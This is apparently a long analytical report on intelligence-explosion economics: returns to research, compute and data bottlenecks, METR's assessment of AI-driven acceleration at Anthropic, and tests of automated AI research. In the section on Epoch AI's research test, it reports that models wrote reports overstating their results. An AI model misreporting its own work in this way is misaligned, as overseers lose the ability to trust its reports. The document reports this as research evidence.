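| **Near ceiling** | AI software doubles in efficiency twice, in 30 and then 19 days, and stops at four times its starting level. | Parents choose the best of ten embryos once, which adds at most about 9 IQ points to researchers who start work 25 years later. |
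| **Distant ceiling** | AI software doubles in efficiency twenty times in about five months and becomes a million times as efficient. | Growth with p = 0.8 raises efficiency a thousandfold in 15 years and a millionfold in 74. |

If p = 0.8 and the ceiling is distant, people have decades to respond, although AI eventually becomes as capable as it would after fast growth.

The two examples of fast growth are identical for the first 49 days, so nobody could tell them apart by measuring the growth rate during that time.

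## Whether ideas, computing power and experiments hold progress back

The growth models for AI software take r, the returns to research, as given and assume that nothing else runs short. In a real laboratory, good ideas may get harder to find, experiments need chips, some tasks may still need people, and training needs data. A shortage of any of these could slow a takeoff or stop it. A takeoff slowed from one year to three would still leave people little time to respond.

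### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, had come to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad uses this growth in effort as an argument against Bostrom.

The figure shows that ideas became harder to find, but it doesn't show that a growing population of AI researchers would fail to keep up. Research effort grew 18-fold over 43 years, which is just over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. The method that researchers now apply to AI software puts r at about 5 for chips, far above the threshold of 1.

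Chip progress nevertheless stayed roughly exponential, because denser chips did not add researchers. Companies had to find, train and pay each one, and their number grew by about 7 percent a year. When AI does the research, doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so slightly more than four doublings produce the 18-fold increase. Copies may duplicate each other's work, and AI software may be a harder field than chip design, so the argument depends on the value of r for AI software.

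### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. Eth and Davidson did this for several areas of software, measuring effort by the number of human researchers, and concluded that r is probably above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year and research staff at leading laboratories about 1.24 times, which gives an r of 1.07.

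Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, writing for Forethought, based theirs on progress in computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, used language models and computer vision.

| Estimate | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None | 1 to 4 |
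| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values of r are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above 1. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency grows. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old types of model with and without particular innovations, and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a gain of only about 2.6-fold that is independent of scale. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, this smaller gain gives an r of about 0.1.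 Measuring efficiency growth by the falling price of running models with a fixed score on a science test gives an r of about 1.4.

The growth of research effort is uncertain too, because laboratories have been buying more chips as well as hiring more people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each input by its share of spending. It estimates that staff and experimental computing both grew about threefold a year. If software efficiency also tripled each year, r is 1. The paper cites another estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when it covers training and everything done to a model afterwards, which would make r about 2.1.

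An r below 1 would rule out an explosion that sustains itself, but not a few very fast years.

A more serious weakness of all these estimates is that they come from years when researchers and chips increased together, whereas a software intelligence explosion would multiply the researchers while the chips stayed the same.

### Whether thought can replace computing power

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it doesn't. Suppose a laboratory's research effort depends equally on researchers, L, and computing power for experiments, K. A standard formula for the combined effort is

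(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. (When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.) The table starts with one unit of each input, then adds researchers but no chips.

| Researchers | Complements (σ = 0.5) | Borderline (σ = 1) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
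| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If σ is 0.5, a million researchers achieve no more than twice as much as one, because they spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments. If σ is 2, they achieve 250,000 times as much as one researcher.

Either case is plausible for AI research. Researchers with more time to think can choose better experiments and try ideas on small models first, which saves computing power. But they still have to test their ideas, and some that work on small models fail on large ones.

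Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek balanced the two between 2014 and 2024. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use 2^σ times as much computing per researcher. That is four times as much if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the laboratories bought so much more of it per researcher that Whitfill and Wu put σ at 2.58, which suggests that the two are strong substitutes.

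The second version of the analysis instead counts how many experiments near the size of a leading model a laboratory can afford, because a realistic experiment may need more computing power as the leading models grow. Each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

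The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but it may have changed a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and experiments used the other 90 percent.

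This assumption weakens the second version most, because it makes the number of large experiments constant by definition and puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation. The first version is more reliable, but its result depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 indicates complements, but 0.89 is within the margin of error of 1.

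If σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion depends on r as before. If σ is below 1, any fixed stock of chips limits total research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas did become easier to find, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion.

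Eth and Davidson expect a way round the shortage, since better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that the same algorithms make the leading models effectively larger, so the number of experiments at that scale doesn't rise. Small experiments would help more, because if a laboratory can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many experiments. But that gain would come only once, so to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will perform from small ones, and nobody has measured whether they can.

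Better algorithms may also need more chips to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power used in training and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing unless the laboratory buys more chips. They suggest a less gloomy reading of the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, in which researchers developed algorithms for large scales because they expected more computing power every year. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might have found different algorithms.

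A shortage of computing power could stop an intelligence explosion that relies on software alone. It would be much less likely to stop progress altogether, because the world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. AI research would continue at a pace set by the supply of chips, roughly as it has so far.

### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which tasks are complements, so the slowest ones limit output. Tadepalli models AI research in nearly the same way, as a set of many tasks, some share of which AI can do while people have to do the rest.

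In this model, people leave the automated tasks and concentrate on what remains. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work and has unlimited computing power. If extra output on one task can't make up at all for too little on another, research runs at most ten times as fast as it would with people alone. If it can to some extent, the limit is higher, about 370 times at the value Tadepalli uses (σ = 0.61, here for substitution between tasks). When AI does 99 percent of the work, the limits are 100 times and about 134,000 times, respectively.

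The limit therefore rises as AI takes over more tasks. An explosion requires the limit to rise fast enough and AI to become more efficient. If AI learns to do more tasks but runs no more efficiently, the laboratory only spreads the same computing power over more work. Tadepalli shows that both kinds of progress must exceed a threshold, and that extra progress of one kind can't make up for too little of the other.

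Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the automated share from METR's time horizons. The time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still have to do. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of this progress to software and the rest to growth in computing power. On these figures, the returns from automating more tasks are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The returns from efficiency are 1.07, as in the table of estimates.

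Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. This figure depends on how the ranges were chosen, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and knowing its true rate of growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

The estimate for automation is weaker than it looks. It assumes that if an AI can complete a tidy, clearly specified test task, it can also do real research tasks that take people equally long. But choosing a research direction may take an expert an afternoon and still be beyond a model that can do programming tasks that take people a week. The estimate also assumes that very long tasks follow the same statistical pattern as the shorter ones METR has timed.

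The model also leaves out factors that would favour an intelligence explosion. AI research never becomes fully automated in it, and an AI with better judgement than any human researcher counts only as a more efficient researcher. The model doesn't include the computing power needed for experiments either, but adding that would make an explosion less likely.

Weak links can also produce short bursts of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that needs two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computation, making one a thousand times more efficient cuts the total by slightly less than half. Progress is rapid until the improved algorithm uses almost no computation, then stalls. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become only twice as fast.

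A weak link holds back progress permanently only if AI can never do the task. Otherwise, it holds back progress until AI can do it, which might take weeks or many years.

### Experiments, training runs and factories

More researchers can run more experiments at once if they have enough chips, but they can't always shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the one before. Suppose finding an improvement takes five week-long experiments in a row. A laboratory that pursues one line of research can then make about ten improvements a year, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. If each improvement doubles the efficiency of its AI, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in a year, compared with about 60 percent if each adds 5 percent.

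Minimum durations rule out what Ord calls singular growth, but they still allow a fast takeoff. Training runs are the easiest of these delays to shorten.

Chip factories and physical tests are harder to speed up. Whether they slow takeoff depends on how far software can improve without them. If better software could yield another thousandfold gain on existing chips, takeoff might be over before a factory that takes three years to build could open. If software gains run out early, or experiments need more and more chips, each further step has to wait for construction. Several such steps, or one that requires a new kind of manufacturing equipment, could stretch takeoff over decades.

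### Data

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply of good text grows slowly. Laboratories respond by using AI to produce training data. Training indiscriminately on a model's own output can lead to model collapse, but in mathematics and programming a computer can check the results. A laboratory can generate many problems, keep the solutions that pass, and train the next model on them. It can also build simulated environments in which an AI practises a task and receives a score.

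People learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have needed many orders of magnitude more. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson argues that automated researchers would probably find a similarly efficient way to learn, and fairly quickly. A system that had learned to master one digital field after another might then need only a small amount of human data for work in the physical world. Laboratories already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to supply what they need.

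Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Some of it is unrecorded knowledge held by people who run large computing clusters or make chips, and some would have to come from studies that nobody has done. Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering the AI's questions. Collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would probably fail, and researchers would have to learn how to use this kind of data. Reed thinks such delays could add several years to a takeoff.

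Building simulated environments also takes scarce expertise. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds them for leading laboratories, told Transformer that designing tasks about attacks on AI systems takes specialists, and that there are only so many good ones to hire. An AI could design the tasks instead, but only if it already understood the subject well enough to make them realistic. For messy real-world work, the training is meant to produce that understanding.

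Feedback can be slow even when data is plentiful. It may take ten years to learn whether a decision about how to run a company was right. An AI that learns more efficiently needs fewer examples, but each example still takes just as long.

The data shortage also affects the estimates of r. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms is actually progress in data, such as better filtering of web text and better practice tasks. If so, some of the past gains in efficiency came from people writing, selecting and checking material rather than from better algorithms. Developers can probably make the gain from filtering out bad text only once. AI may be able to produce many more good practice tasks, although its advantage is greatest where a computer can check the answers.

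This suggests an uneven takeoff. AI research is largely digital and its results are fairly easy to test, so a shortage of data may not slow it much. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy uses. The narrow abilities could start to improve faster while the broad ones kept improving at their old pace. AI might then become superhuman at programming and mathematics years before it did in management or medicine, because feedback in those fields is slow.

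### Naam's calculation

In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam tried to work out how far the whole loop is from sustaining itself. He concluded that, on present data, it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, later restated the argument in steps:

1. AI is less independent in real research than on benchmarks. In OpenAI's own research, its models reached an 80 percent success rate without human help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes.
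2. More AI activity leads to much smaller gains in useful work. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher.
3. Extra training and extra thinking time both bring diminishing gains in ability, so keeping up the same pace takes more and more resources.
4. The gain that comes back at the end of the loop is therefore too small to produce another gain of the same size.

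A formula from Cunningham and colleagues helps to check the size of the gap. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of software progress

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the returns to research are 1. They estimate the last number at 6.5, which means doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15 percent.

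To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The researchers think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold increase over 16 points is only about 9 percent per point. The next table applies their formula to other speed-ups over the same 16 points.

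| Speed-up of research over 16 points | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.11 | 9.4 |
| 1.6 times | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| About 12 times | 1 | 1 |

In this framework, Naam's five to ten corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 to 1.6. The increase in experiments at OpenAI falls at the upper end of that range, so the conclusion is reasonable if experiments per researcher are a fair measure of research. They may not be, because a researcher who uses AI to choose better experiments could make faster progress while running the same number.

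The result is also sensitive to the other numbers. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns to research are 2.1, and a fourfold speed-up gives a loop strength of about 1.2, which is enough for the loop to sustain itself.

The gain per point may also have risen over time, which an average would not show. If the first 12 points had raised research effort by half and the last 4 had brought it to four times the starting level, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last 4 would have added more than 25 percent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. A loop that was too weak on average over the past two years could therefore become strong enough without any breakthrough.

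### The choice of axes

Part of Naam's case is that diminishing returns to the number of AI researchers, whether they follow a power law or a logarithm, couldn't sustain the loop. When output follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling it takes four times the input, and with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are weaker still, since each tenfold increase in input adds the same amount of output.

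But the shape of a curve depends on what the vertical axis measures. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 5 ECI points, the returns in points are logarithmic. By a rule of thumb that Naam takes from Epoch AI, 5 points also correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the returns in time horizon follow a power law with an exponent of 0.3. Neither measure is the correct one, so a flat curve on a benchmark doesn't show that the loop is weak.

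This objection does not affect the product of the three numbers. If each unit of ability were five times as large, it would add about five times as much to research effort, but software progress would yield a fifth as many units, so the changes would cancel. A different scale for intelligence therefore wouldn't change Naam's estimate of five to ten, provided that every step used the same scale, though the estimate's inputs are still open to criticism.

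In experiments, adding more agents gets a set of problems solved faster but soon stops helping with harder ones. In his argument about large teams, Naam counts only solving harder problems as a gain in intelligence. That is the right measure if AI research depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs. If it depends on many ordinary improvements, the number of problems solved per month drives the self-improvement loop, and extra agents help considerably more.

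### Where optimists and sceptics disagree

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reduces the dispute to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The parameter r is meant to measure this, but the two sides also make different assumptions about the work itself.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to advance in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years. He argues that in both fields, persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas uncover many results people have missed. Automated researchers would also think roughly ten times as fast as people and never stop, so each could do around fifty times as much work in a week.

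The comparison assumes that thought can replace computing power. But a new training method, unlike a mathematical proof, has to be tested by experiment. If experiments and researchers are complements, fifty times as much thinking without more experiments brings much less than fifty times as much progress. Patel, though optimistic, suspects that AI will need enormous amounts of data from human experts in every field it is meant to master, according to Transformer. Both views can be right if AI research is unusually easy to practise and check.

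Tadepalli points out that Jones's equation also assumes enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that seems absurd, there is reason to doubt calculations that consider only the number of AI copies. This objection applies to copies of a mediocre AI researcher, but is much weaker if each copy is as good as Radford.

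Sceptics also expect friction to increase as AI takes over more of the process. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and computing power will bring increasing repetition and waste. It cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence would make the next one harder. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. An r below 1 would make costs rise, but they could also rise with an r above 1 while people still do most of the research.

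None of these arguments is decisive. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam is sceptical about an explosion, but he expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has.

Laboratories could resolve some of the disagreement themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, to see whether more of one makes up for less of the other. This would be expensive, though using AI agents in place of some of the people could reduce the cost. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

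## What the use of AI in AI research has shown so far

In September 2026, Naam estimated from published figures that the loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. In November, METR, which had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code too.

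### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, the article reports. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that they never tried the unreleased models themselves.

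METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as its main measure. METR estimates that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of difficulty among the test tasks. Brinsa reports that other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

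The estimate also depends on which models are included. An earlier Anthropic document had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

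A short record also makes it hard to say when the trend changed, and the estimated speedup can depend heavily on that date. After announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic estimated that growth rose 1.9 times (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times (from 15.7 to 67.4) if it came one model later, with Opus 4.6.

METR combined the index with its other evidence, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR warns that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup.

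Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

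The redactions matter most for METR's assessment of bottlenecks, because readers can see only its conclusion. METR saw no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. That would be important evidence about takeoff, but METR says it isn't confident in the assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, since METR says that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

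METR took no payment, but its access depended on Anthropic's consent. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

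In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but contradicted Anthropic on its early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

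### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the present acceleration to AI, but calls this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more.

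Anthropic staff also answered informal Slack polls by clicking on emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

METR gives these answers very little weight, with good reason. In its early 2025 trial with experienced developers, tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, though they believed it was making them faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so that figure is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing.

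"Twelve times as productive" is also ambiguous. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean that Anthropic valued having its AI as much as having employees who did everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely. A person who produces four times as much may be doing a lot of work that was not worth doing before.

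A formula gives a rough idea of how large the gain would have to be. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research models the speed of software progress as

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If computing power for experiments is fixed, doubling the speed of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour. But only part of the progress on a capability index comes from software. Suppose half of it used to come from larger training runs. METR is confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not speed up, so software progress would have to triple for total progress to double. With computing power for experiments still fixed, that takes about 7.4 times as much labour, which is below the factor of 12 in the Slack polls but well above the factor of 4 that Redwood Research finds hard to believe.

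More experiments would make the result easier to explain, since tripling both inputs also triples the speed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that something like this happened. When AI makes researchers more productive, each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more. After accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

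The formula shows why the share falls. Doubling labour alone makes software progress 46 percent faster, while doubling both inputs makes it 100 percent faster, so extra labour accounts for a little under half of the gain. METR ruled out faster growth in computing for training, which is separate from computing for experiments.

If Anthropic bought the additional chips because of AI, it is fair to say that AI caused the whole increase. But the chips' share of the gain matters for predicting future progress, because a software intelligence explosion can't depend on buying more chips. If they account for more than half of Anthropic's gain, the feedback loop in software is weaker than METR's figures suggest, and further acceleration depends on how quickly factories can supply chips and investors can pay for them.

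### Writing the code and doing the research

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures are much larger than a doubling of progress, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 50 on programming and 50 on choosing experiments, interpreting results and discussing them. AI then writes 90 percent of the code. The remaining tenth is the hardest part and takes people 20 days, and they spend another 10 telling the AI what to write and reviewing its code. Programming now takes 30 days, so the whole project takes 80, and research is 1.25 times as fast.

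If AI wrote all the code instantly and nobody had to review it, the project would take 50 days instead of 100. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the labour without adding computing power speeds up software progress by only 46 percent. For a much larger speedup, AI has to help with the other half of the work, which is choosing and interpreting experiments. If AI also halved the time spent on that, the project would take 25 days and research would be four times as fast.

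If coding is about half of the work at Anthropic, AI that only did coding could not have produced the acceleration METR describes. Then either AI already helps with the rest of the research, or other inputs grew.

Another reason the amount of code is a poor measure is that AI makes it easy to write long programs, small tools and versions that nobody keeps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer but warned that the figure overstated the gain in productivity.

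A more relevant measure is the share of research that AI leads. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A company would also hand over the easiest projects first, so 26 percent of the work may produce much less than 26 percent of the progress. The increase over six months is harder to dismiss than the 26 percent figure itself, unless the models' self-ratings also became more lenient.

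Google DeepMind shows that a laboratory can automate most of its coding without any visible change in its rate of progress. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

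Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite in an interview that The News International covered in late November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The situation may have changed in the intervening weeks, but both statements could also be true. Steady progress requires more effort as ideas get harder to find. If AI supplied most of that extra effort, it would be a major factor even if the index kept rising along the same straight line.

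In that case the loop would be working but not accelerating. A company describing its progress publicly also has reasons to sound sometimes impressive and sometimes reassuring, so METR's numbers deserve more weight than either statement, despite the redactions.

### Giving AI a whole research problem

Most benchmarks of AI research use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and models have done very well on them. According to Anthropic, success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent fifteen months later. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that such tests are too narrow to show whether AI can automate research, much of which has no easily verified answer.

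In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a more demanding test. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

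This evidence covers only one method and a handful of models. The human result is also a demanding standard, because researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that work. A laboratory could afford to be just as selective with its AI. If one attempt in fifty matched the human method, and each attempt cost $5,000, a success would cost $250,000, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing. But the laboratory would have to find the one good result among fifty exaggerated reports.

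In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and judges who have already answered a question may favour their own approach. Still, the agents were good at the engineering, which AI also does for Anthropic's engineers, but their research as a whole was not good enough.

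These results are more consistent with METR's account than they first appear. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assisted them, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. METR also heard of "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. AI that cannot do the research alone can still double its pace by assisting researchers, but those researchers then limit how much faster the work can go.

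### AlphaEvolve

AI has already improved the infrastructure it runs on in a few areas. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that keeps a collection of programs, generates changes to them with Gemini models and automatically tests each new version. The best versions become the starting point for further changes. The method is similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that AlphaEvolve improves other programs instead of its own code.

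AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres. The rule recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide, which would otherwise stand idle, for example because a machine has run out of memory while its processors are still free. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method previously known for that case, which dated from 1969, needed 49.

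In the result closest to Good's loop, AlphaEvolve used a Gemini model to speed up a piece of matrix multiplication code that Google runs when it trains Gemini. The code became 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent, so the model helped to produce its successor slightly sooner.

The two percentages differ because running the code took up only about 5 percent of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve cut that to zero, training would be only about 5 percent shorter. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback loop takes months.

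AlphaEvolve is still some of the clearest evidence that the loop exists, since Google could measure the improvement directly and uses it in practice. It also saved skilled labour by doing in days what had taken engineers months. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic test for every problem, and the speed of a program is easy to test. Tests in research on training methods are often misleading, and A-Evolve-Training had to detect that its own test was.

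### Forecasts that rest on the same report

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term means AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even the member with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also now give AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

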